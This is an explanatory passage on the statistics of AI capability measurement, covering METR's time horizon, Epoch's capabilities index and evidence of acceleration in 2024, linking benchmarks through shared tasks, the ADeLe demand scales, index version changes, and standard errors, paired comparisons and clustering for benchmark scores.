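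Mokken scaling does not assume a fixed curve, only that the expected score never falls as ability rises, so it can establish the order of systems but not the size of the differences between them. For example, an analyst could change the abilities of three systems from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 10, stretch every benchmark's curve to match, and obtain the same expected scores.

The psychologist Joel Michell pointed out that the distances Rasch's model derives from its curve depend on irregularity in the answers. If, for each question, every system above a certain ability passed and every system below it failed, the results would show only an order, not how far apart the questions' thresholds were. Lewis mentions a possible defence, that a probability of success contains more information than a strict pass or fail. This defence works only if the irregularity comes from ability itself and not from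 unrelated noise.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people need for it, instead of inferring it from AI results. People with relevant skills first do the tasks, and their working time gives each task a length *t*. The AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task length:

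$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log h-\log t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The formula resembles the one for Epoch's index, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, but here the slope varies by AI model instead of by benchmark.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. It then succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds that often, is only about 12 minutes.

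The time horizon is measured in minutes and has a true zero, so ratios make sense. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, Opus 4.6 therefore reaches a 50% success rate at a task length about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5.

### Whether a longer horizon means greater capability

Opus 4.6 has more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, but it is not necessarily more than twice as capable. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by the upgrade would represent more progress than all earlier AI development up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's index, the upgrade added 5 points, about a fifth of the 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

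Estimates of horizons this long are uncertain, and at the 80% horizon the upgrade adds only about 40% of the earlier total. But the difficulty would remain even with perfect data, because anything that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in its whole previous history.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how the time people need depends on a task's difficulty. Psychologists often model this time as rising exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to the person's ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's code, but few would call them ten times as capable. A "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people, so if METR had hired people who took twice as long on everything, all horizons would double, but the ratios between models and the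 growth rate would stay the same.

How large an improvement looks depends on the scale used to measure it. According to Epoch AI's data, between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the average score on METR's tasks rose by 8 percentage points (from 67% to 75%), the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.5 (from 114 to 289 minutes), and the index rose by 6 points (from 143.8 to 149.9).

Twice the task length may not mean twice the value, even to an employer who pays by the hour. The time horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found first a 20% loss of productivity and later a 20% gain, with many caveats. An employer could not have worked out from the horizon alone how much time the models saved.

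Ho and colleagues tested how closely their index follows the time horizon. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, and used the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. In minutes, the relation is

$$h=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

The horizon therefore doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 points on Epoch's present scale. The prediction for a single model can still be far from the measured value. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula predicts 8 minutes, but METR measured 19.

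The relation also explains why the two charts look so different. When the index grows by 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months, so the same progress is a straight line on the index chart and an exponential curve on the horizon chart. The high R² shows that the two measures largely agree about the models, but it can't show which of them is proportional to capability.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

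An acceleration on Epoch's index would be an increase in the slope of its trend. Ho and colleagues looked for one by fitting two joined straight lines to the best models' abilities over time. The fitted lines meet in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The slope increased by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they required to count it as an acceleration.

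They also tested this method on synthetic data with a known trend. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. A threshold low enough to include the real result of 1.95 would produce at least as many false alarms.

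Even a positive result from such a detector would be modest evidence of acceleration. If steady and accelerating progress seemed equally likely beforehand, and the detector caught every true acceleration, an alarm would still have a 28% chance of being false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector only to flag cases for further investigation.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to December 2025. The pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the break again in April 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, judged by one standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% judged by another. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration on this index is therefore likely, but its size and timing are uncertain.

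Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checked how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. In the straight-line fits, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

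The fourth measure, based on a newer version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so Epoch warns that the speed-up may not be general.

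There is little sign of further acceleration since then. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best index value had risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For non-reasoning models, the figure is 6 points a year.

The earlier objection about unequal intervals does not fully rule out the 2024 result. A smooth conversion to another scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden change in slope by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Only a conversion whose own slope changes suddenly at that point could remove the change. However, the data do not show whether the 2024 change was sudden, and a gradual acceleration could disappear on another scale.

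### Steeper benchmarks as a rival explanation

Lewis proposes that the measure itself changed in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. In Lewis's analysis of Epoch's data, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the fit doesn't penalize large values, they are about twice as steep.

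The fit converts the same rise in score into a smaller index gain on a steeper benchmark, so steeper slopes do not necessarily distort the index. The index exaggerates progress only if the fit makes the newer slopes too shallow relative to the older ones. To explain the whole change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the newer slopes would have to be 46% too shallow, and Lewis does not show an error that large.

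A change in the mix of skills that the benchmarks measure is a more plausible cause. Suppose that reasoning always improves by 16 points a year and everything else by 6. If reasoning makes up 20% of what the older benchmarks measure and 90% of what the newer ones measure, the index goes from rising 8 points a year to rising 15, although no skill is improving faster than before.

The time horizon could have a similar problem. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are short single actions, and most of the others are longer. If a long task has many steps that must all succeed, as with the 27 checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, a small gain per step raises the completion rate much more than it would on a short task. Models started to move from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time their scores began to rise faster.

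Lewis supports this by showing that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls, rather than rises, by about 25% when the data are changed so that it passes all the short tasks it had failed. A single curve is fitted to both short and long tasks, so when the model passes every short task, the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If both measures changed when reasoning tests began to dominate, their agreement about 2024 is not independent confirmation.

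Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the index correctly allows for this. The older ones may also look shallow because most of the tested models are recent and score near the top. The evidence that models improved faster after 2024 is good for programming and mathematics tests but much weaker for models' abilities in general. Running old and new models on one broad set of tasks, with weights fixed in advance, would be a better test than refitting the existing scores.

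### How Anthropic uses the slope

AI companies have reason to look for an acceleration, because if AI models do more of the research on their successors, new models may improve faster and the index may rise more steeply. Anthropic therefore includes the trend on its own version of Epoch's index in its system cards, the safety and capability reports it publishes with new models. According to a second-hand account on the website Globaia, METR found a higher figure than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

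A few models could plausibly make such a difference. If five models released at half-year intervals lie exactly on a line that rises 14 points a year, raising only the last model's score by 4 points increases the fitted slope to 15.6 points a year. A published slope should therefore be accompanied by a list of the models and dates it covers.

A steeper slope also does not show what caused it. The change in 2024 coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. A company can also get a sudden jump by training a much larger model. AI could also speed up the research without changing the slope, if improvements are becoming harder to find.

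Surveys of how people use the models also provide evidence, but it is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the report's argument for overlooking a substantial acceleration before full automation.

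The slope doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it can show faster progress only after that progress has produced models to test. Noise lengthens the delay. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made the detector take about four times as long.

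## Comparing systems tested on different tasks

The fairest comparison runs every model on the same tasks with the same task weights, but this is often unavailable. If a buyer's work contains the index's tasks in different proportions, only the weights change, and arithmetic limits how much a score can change. If two systems took tests that only partly overlap, comparing their results requires an assumption about the shared tasks. If the buyer cares about tasks that nobody has tried on either system, the range of possible scores is wide unless someone can predict the results.

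### The same tasks with new weights

Suppose that two task distributions, μ and ν, give different weights to the same tasks. The total variation distance between them is the share of the weight that has to move to turn one into the other:

$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |\nu_t-\mu_t|$$

Call this share δ. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the tasks that gain weight add between 0 and δ to the index, and the tasks that lose weight subtract between 0 and δ. The index therefore changes by at most δ in either direction:

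$$|I_\nu(A)-I_\mu(A)| \le d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)$$

The index changes by the full δ only if the system scores 1 on every task that loses weight and 0 on every task that gains it, or the reverse. If the family scores are public, a reader can replace this limit with δ times the difference between the system's highest and lowest family scores. For A in the two-system example, that is 0.70δ. Switching to the office-heavy weights used earlier moved 25% of the weight but lowered A's index by only 0.05.

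A close ranking can reverse after a much smaller shift. Moving a weight of δ from coding to visual puzzles lowers A's index by 0.70δ and B's by 0.10δ, so A's lead becomes 0.025 − 0.60δ. The lead disappears when 4.2% of the weight has moved, with both indices at 0.571. No smaller shift between families can make the indices equal, because coding is one of A's best families relative to B and visual puzzles are its worst. If the weights of single tasks can change too, it is enough to move 1.25%, the weight of five tasks out of 400, from tasks that only A solved to tasks that only B solved.

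A pass/fail claim is more fragile than an average when the score is near the threshold. If A's average is exactly 0.600, "A solves at least 60% of the tasks" is true, but any shift from coding to visual puzzles makes it false, even if the average barely changes. "A solves at least 55%" remains true under any shift of up to 7% between task families. As with Majumdar's fragility result, the claim's robustness depends on the margin above the threshold. A ranking is also a pass/fail claim, with a threshold of zero for one system's lead over another.

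Total variation counts a move between two nearly identical tasks as much as a move from coding to puzzles. Majumdar also mentions the Wasserstein distance, which counts moves between similar tasks as smaller. It gives a tighter limit only if a system scores about the same on similar tasks, and AI models often don't. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes to a task can lead to very different outcomes, and that models may solve very hard college mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic.

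### Linking through shared tasks

In the earlier example of missing scores, systems G and H were tested on different benchmarks, except for one they shared. In psychometrics, "linking" means using shared tasks to put two sets of results on one scale.

Suppose evaluators tested older models on one battery of benchmarks and newer models on another, with four benchmarks appearing in both. They fit the Rasch model to each group's results separately and set the zero of each scale at the group's average ability. The shared benchmarks then look easier on the newer models' scale because those models are stronger.

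| Shared benchmark | Difficulty, older models | Difficulty, newer models | Fall in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Q | 1.0 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| R | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| S | 3.0 | −0.6 | 3.6 |

The average fall is an estimate of how much more able the newer models are. It is 2.0 units across benchmarks P, Q and R, but including S raises it to 2.4. The extra 0.4 would multiply the newer models' estimated odds of success, relative to the older models' odds, by about 1.5 on every task.

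Linking works only if each shared task has the same difficulty, relative to the other shared tasks, in both groups. This condition is called measurement invariance, and S violates it. To test for it, evaluators can compare the two sets of difficulties, as in the table, and check whether any discrepancy is larger than chance would explain. They can also take older and newer models that are equally able according to the other shared benchmarks and compare their results on the suspect one. With the figures above, if an older model had a 40% chance of solving a task in S, an equally able newer model would have a 77% chance.

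Evaluators can then leave S out of the link and estimate its difficulty separately for each group. Zhu ran this kind of test by checking whether similarly able models of different ages scored differently on the anchor benchmarks. Fixing the values of anchor models, as Epoch AI does, sets the zero and unit of a scale but does not keep the tasks' difficulties stable.

### People and models

The condition fails badly when one group is people and the other is AI models. Suppose people solve 95% of a set of visual puzzles and 30% of a set of science questions, while a model solves 30% of the puzzles and 85% of the questions. Rasch's model turns the differences in log-odds into differences in ability. People are therefore 3.8 units ahead of the model if the two groups are linked through the puzzles, but 2.6 units behind if they are linked through the science questions.

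Using both sets puts people 0.6 units ahead, but only because we chose one set of each kind. Adding more science questions would put the model ahead. These numbers are invented, but the real results on ARC-AGI and GPQA have the same pattern, which is why the version of Epoch's index that includes people uses four abilities. Anyone who places a model at "human level" on a linked scale should therefore name the tasks that connect the model to the people.

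### Practice on the same kind of task

An invariance check can find only tasks that stand out from the other shared tasks. If the newer models have been trained for all the shared tasks, every one becomes easier for them by a similar amount, and the linked scores include the effect of that training as if it were general ability.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt describe the underlying problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Training on the test task means using knowledge of the type of task in a benchmark to train a model, for instance by including many exercises in the same format. It differs from training on leaked test items and is not cheating. But developers do it to different degrees, so two models with equal scores may not be equally able.

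*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks for work in a computer terminal. It compares each task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This comparison can be used to remove copied training tasks, but a model trained on the remaining ones has still had plenty of practice in terminal work.

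Suppose this model and another without such practice both solve 60% of a set of terminal tasks. A company that needs terminal work done today can treat them as equal, because skill gained through practice is real skill. But if the same practice would raise the second model to 70%, the two differ in ability despite their equal scores, and those scores may poorly predict how they compare on unfamiliar work.

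Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before comparing them. This makes the models' preparation more equal, but evaluators need permission and money to train each one. The scores also apply to the retrained models, not the versions that customers can use.

### Tasks that nobody has tested

No shared task can help if part of the distribution is entirely untested. Let *u* be the weight of the untested tasks and *x̄* the system's average on the rest. The untested tasks can contribute anything from 0 to *u*, so

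$$(1-u)\,\bar{x} \;\le\; I(A) \;\le\; (1-u)\,\bar{x}+u$$

If untested tasks carry 20% of the weight and system A scores 0.60 on the rest, A's index is between 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 and 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. This range does not include chance variation in the score on the tested tasks. Publishers who leave out the untested tasks and report 0.60 are assuming that A would score 0.60 on them too.

The ranking becomes uncertain much sooner than the individual values suggest. When B scores 0.575 on the tested tasks, A's lead could be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.22. A would be certain to stay ahead only if the untested tasks had less than 2.4% of the weight.

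Testing another task family narrows A's range by that family's weight, so evaluators should start with the untested family with the most weight. They can also narrow the range with an assumption they are willing to defend. For example, if A would do no better on the untested tasks than on the tested ones, its index is at most 0.60.

A task's name is weak support for such an assumption. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compare four benchmarks that all supposedly test mathematical reasoning. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Someone who had seen only the GSM8K score could have badly overestimated how the model would do on the hard part of OlymMATH.

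### ADeLe's demand scales

Zhou and colleagues try to predict such results with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which uses 18 scales to rate what each question demands. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared in training data, and volume, which reflects how long the question takes to complete. ADeLe also rates separately how hard the answer is to guess.

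Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a written description and three example questions for every level. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o assigned the levels to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, but all five had co-written the paper.

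To estimate a model's ability on a scale, the method uses the questions where no other demand is higher than the one on that scale. It fits a curve of success rate against demand level, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science is 4.3. The model answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40% without changing the estimated ability.

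This offers a way to compare two models that answered different questions, because each model's estimate uses only its own results. It assumes that questions with the same ratings are about equally hard for a given model, instead of assuming measurement invariance. The *ADELE technical blog* states the broader premise that all cognitive tasks share common ground, which a moderate number of basic capabilities may capture.

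The meaning of the levels also depends on a rule of thumb. Roughly one person in 100 should be able to solve a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 a question at level 5. Zhou and colleagues leave properly calibrating these proportions to future work. They call the scales ratio scales, which means level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, but the ratings alone do not establish that.

The ratings are already useful for checking what a benchmark covers. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to a capability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that capability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. By this standard, TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, are sensitive only to everyday knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks measured exactly the abilities it was supposed to measure. The thresholds are a choice, but the result is another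 reason not to infer a system's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken from the benchmark's name.

### How well ADeLe predicts new results

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this with two alternatives that used the question's text. One made its prediction from an average of numerical codes for the words, and the other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, further trained to make the same prediction.

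Zhou and colleagues measured how well the predictions separate successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures in the table come from their preprint. The averages give more weight to models with higher accuracy, and the calibration error in brackets is the typical gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates.

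| New to the predictor | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.81 (3.2) |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.74 (4.7) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.69 (12.1) | 0.48 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separate successes from failures no better than the trained Llama model does. They do slightly better on new tasks (0.81 versus 0.79), and the gap widens on new benchmarks (0.75 versus 0.69). The word averages do slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because they reflect links between vocabulary and difficulty that don't carry over from one benchmark to another.

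Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure appears to come from misreading GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on questions from familiar tasks. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions, and GPT-4o's value was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

The calibration error matters more for an index, because an index needs the average success rate on the untested tasks, not a forecast for each question. Suppose the method predicts an average of 0.50 for A on the untested 20%, and past errors justify a margin of 0.10. A's index then lies between 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56 and 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.60, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 without the prediction. The overall error on new benchmarks was 3.7 points, so this margin looks cautious. But errors on a single benchmark can be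 larger, and they matter most when one benchmark represents all the untested tasks.

The narrower range would not be reliable for every kind of task or model. The scales cover only text, so they could not predict A's score on untested visual puzzles. For the most accurate of the 15 models, a version of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the loss on new material to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. That shortage would probably weaken predictions more for today's strongest models. A publisher who uses such predictions should also report the range without them.

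### When the index changes version

A new version of an index can involve all of these problems at once, because the publisher changes the weights, keeps some tests and replaces others. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in this way twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026. Astra scored 61 at launch, level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to the company's result as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. On version 4.3, the second of the two updates, Astra scored 53.

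| Model | At Astra's launch | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Astra's value fell because the new versions contained harder tests, not because it had become less capable. The other systems' values fell by more, so Astra moved from 5 points behind Fable to a tie, and from trailing Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to leading it by 5 points.

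Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. To make the index harder to game, it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Astra now led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points. Version 4.3 replaced an older version of Terminal-Bench with a harder one and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Astra's lead grew to 6 points.

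The two tests replaced in version 4.3 together had 15% of the weight. By the total variation bound, replacing them could change a model's value by at most 15 points on the index's 0-to-100 scale, if nothing else changed. The bound does not apply to grading changes, which can alter scores on tests that stay in the index. Version 4.2 also included grading changes, such as corrected answer keys and a new anchor for the Elo ratings.

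Two components account for about 4 points of Astra's 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 19.2 points higher on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% and so adds 1.9 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that Astra's hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it does not know, was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a weight of 5%, that difference adds about 2.1 points. On GDPval-AA, the company's adaptation of GDPval, Astra was about 45 Elo points behind, so a buyer interested mainly in that kind of professional work might prefer the older model.

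Statistical offices face a similar break when they change the basket of a consumer price index. They price both baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. A capability index has no conversion this simple, because a new battery affects each model differently. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 13.5 points on average. Subtracting that from Astra's 61 would give 47.5, but Astra scored 53 on the new battery. The 5.5-point error is larger than most of the gaps between the leading models.

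The publisher can avoid the conversion by running older models on the new version, as Artificial Analysis did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model is no longer available, readers can compare its old value only with other values from the same version. A chart that joined the values 61 and 53 without marking the version change would falsely show a decline.

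## How much an index value can vary by chance

A second test of the same system would rarely give the same value, even with the same version of the index. In the two-system example, A scored 0.600 and B scored 0.575, a gap of 10 tasks out of 400. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on what would change in a second test.

### Four sources of variation

An index value could change if evaluators drew different tasks from the same families, if they ran the same tasks again and got different answers, if the grader made mistakes, or if the publisher chose other task families. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes the differences between runs to the random choices a model makes as it generates text, and to hardware and test environments that do not behave identically each time.

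How much a score varies by chance can depend on whether evaluators reuse the same tasks or draw new ones. Systems C and D, from the earlier discussion of repeated attempts, both solve 50% of tasks on average, but C always solves the same half, while D has an even chance on every attempt. If evaluators repeatedly test both on the same 100 tasks, C's score stays the same and D's typically varies by 5 points. If they draw 100 new tasks each time, both scores typically vary by 5 points.

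Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two parts of the variance. If *p* is the system's chance of solving task *t*, the variance of a single result is

$$\mathrm{Var}_t(p_t) + \mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t(1-p_t)\big]$$

The first term comes from sampling tasks and the second from randomness between runs. For C they are 0.25 and 0, and for D they are 0 and 0.25. A publisher who runs one battery five times and reports the spread is measuring only the second term, so C's score would appear perfectly precise. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for calculating its confidence intervals this way.

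Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends resampling: having the model attempt each task *K* times and averaging the results. This divides the second term of the variance by *K*. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so two attempts reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and more attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The evaluator has to calculate the error from the task averages, because five attempts at each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent results.

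Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. On true/false questions with the same spread of chances, a model at zero temperature always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to pass or certain to fail each one. This triples the part of the variance that resampling cannot remove, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### The standard error of an index

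The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. If a family has *n* pass/fail tasks drawn at random and an average score of *x̄*, the variance of that average is about *x̄*(1 − *x̄*)/*n*. Multiplying the average by its weight *w* multiplies the variance by *w*². The variances of independently drawn families add up, so

$$SE(\hat I)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2\,\frac{\bar{x}_k(1-\bar{x}_k)}{n_k}}$$

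For A, the sum is 0.25² × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16) / 100 = 0.00041, and the standard error is its square root, 0.020. For B, the standard error is 0.025. The 95% confidence interval for A extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of its index value, from 0.56 to 0.64. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with new tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which fits averages well only when there are enough tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals computed this way contained the true score 92.5% of the time. On a very small test, the interval can wrongly imply that there is no uncertainty. A system that solves all 20 tasks has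 an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

Independent, random grader errors are already part of the scatter in the scores, but a grader's bias is not. Suppose the true success rates are 0.600 for A and 0.575 for B, and the grader rejects 5% of each system's successes. If it also accepts 3% of A's failures and 10% of B's, the expected scores are 0.582 for A and 0.589 for B. This reverses the true order, and testing more tasks would make the wrong order look more certain.

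According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If A and B had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.020² + 0.025²) = 0.032, which is larger than A's lead of 0.025. But they attempted the same tasks, and a set that happens to be easy raises both scores. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the difference on each task first:

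$$SE(\hat I_A-\hat I_B)^2 = SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{w_k^2\,\rho_k\,s_{A,k}\,s_{B,k}}{n_k}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of a system's results within a family, and ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same task. With a correlation of 0.3 in every family, the standard error falls to 0.027. Reaching the same standard error with separate sets would take about 40% more tasks. The 95% interval for A's lead is still −0.03 to 0.08, so B may be the better system.

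Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon is 2.5 points ahead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, and Dreadnought is 3.1 points ahead on a programming test with 164. The paired standard errors are 0.7 and 2.1 points, so only Galleon's smaller lead is statistically significant.

Wang measured how much pairing helps with real models. On the same programming test, HumanEval, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. When evaluators also average over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

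Pairing requires each model's result on every task, which many publishers do not release. When those results are unavailable, Wang suggests a rule of thumb, based on many model pairs, that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between models of similar ability, so the rule would slightly understate the standard error for A and B.

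### How many tasks are enough

With *n* tasks in each family and the same correlation, the squared standard error of A's lead is 0.0723/*n*. For a lead of 0.025 to equal 1.96 standard errors, *n* must be about 450, which makes 1,800 tasks in total.

That is still not enough for a reliable test. If A's true lead is 0.025, the measured lead will fall below that value, and so miss the threshold, in about half of all tests. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and here it is only about 50%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which requires a true lead of 2.8 standard errors:

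$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.0723}{0.025^2} \approx 910$$

The publisher would therefore need about 3,600 tasks, nine times as many as in the example. Miller gives a general version of this formula that accounts for collecting several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test detects 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when the model answers each question ten times instead of once.

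### Tasks that come in groups

These formulas assume that the tasks within a family are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one text. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same group, these add the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, clustering made the standard error three times as large.

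For groups of *m* tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four scenarios, or about 23 per scenario. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen here for illustration, the design effect would be about 5.4, and the 91 tasks would give about as much precision as 17 independent ones.

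In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a school maths problem from one template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, intervals that ignored the grouping of problems by template contained the true score 51% of the time.

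Qiu also found that methods that estimate the effect of grouping from the test itself can be unreliable when the test has few groups. With only 10 templates, resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. When all the tasks in a coding test came from one software project, the figure was 0%, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. For the single-attempt score, estimating the correlation from earlier tests with more groups gave intervals that contained the true score 93–98% of the time.

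### Treating the task families as a sample

A standard error of 0.020 applies to the claim that A solves 60% of tasks of these four kinds. Suppose someone claims more broadly that A solves 60% of cognitive tasks in general, and regards the four families as a random sample from a much wider set. The data are then four family averages instead of 400 task results. A's averages have a standard deviation of 0.316, so the standard error is 0.316/√4 = 0.158.

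| Standard error | A | B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families fixed | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Families as a random sample | 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.138 |

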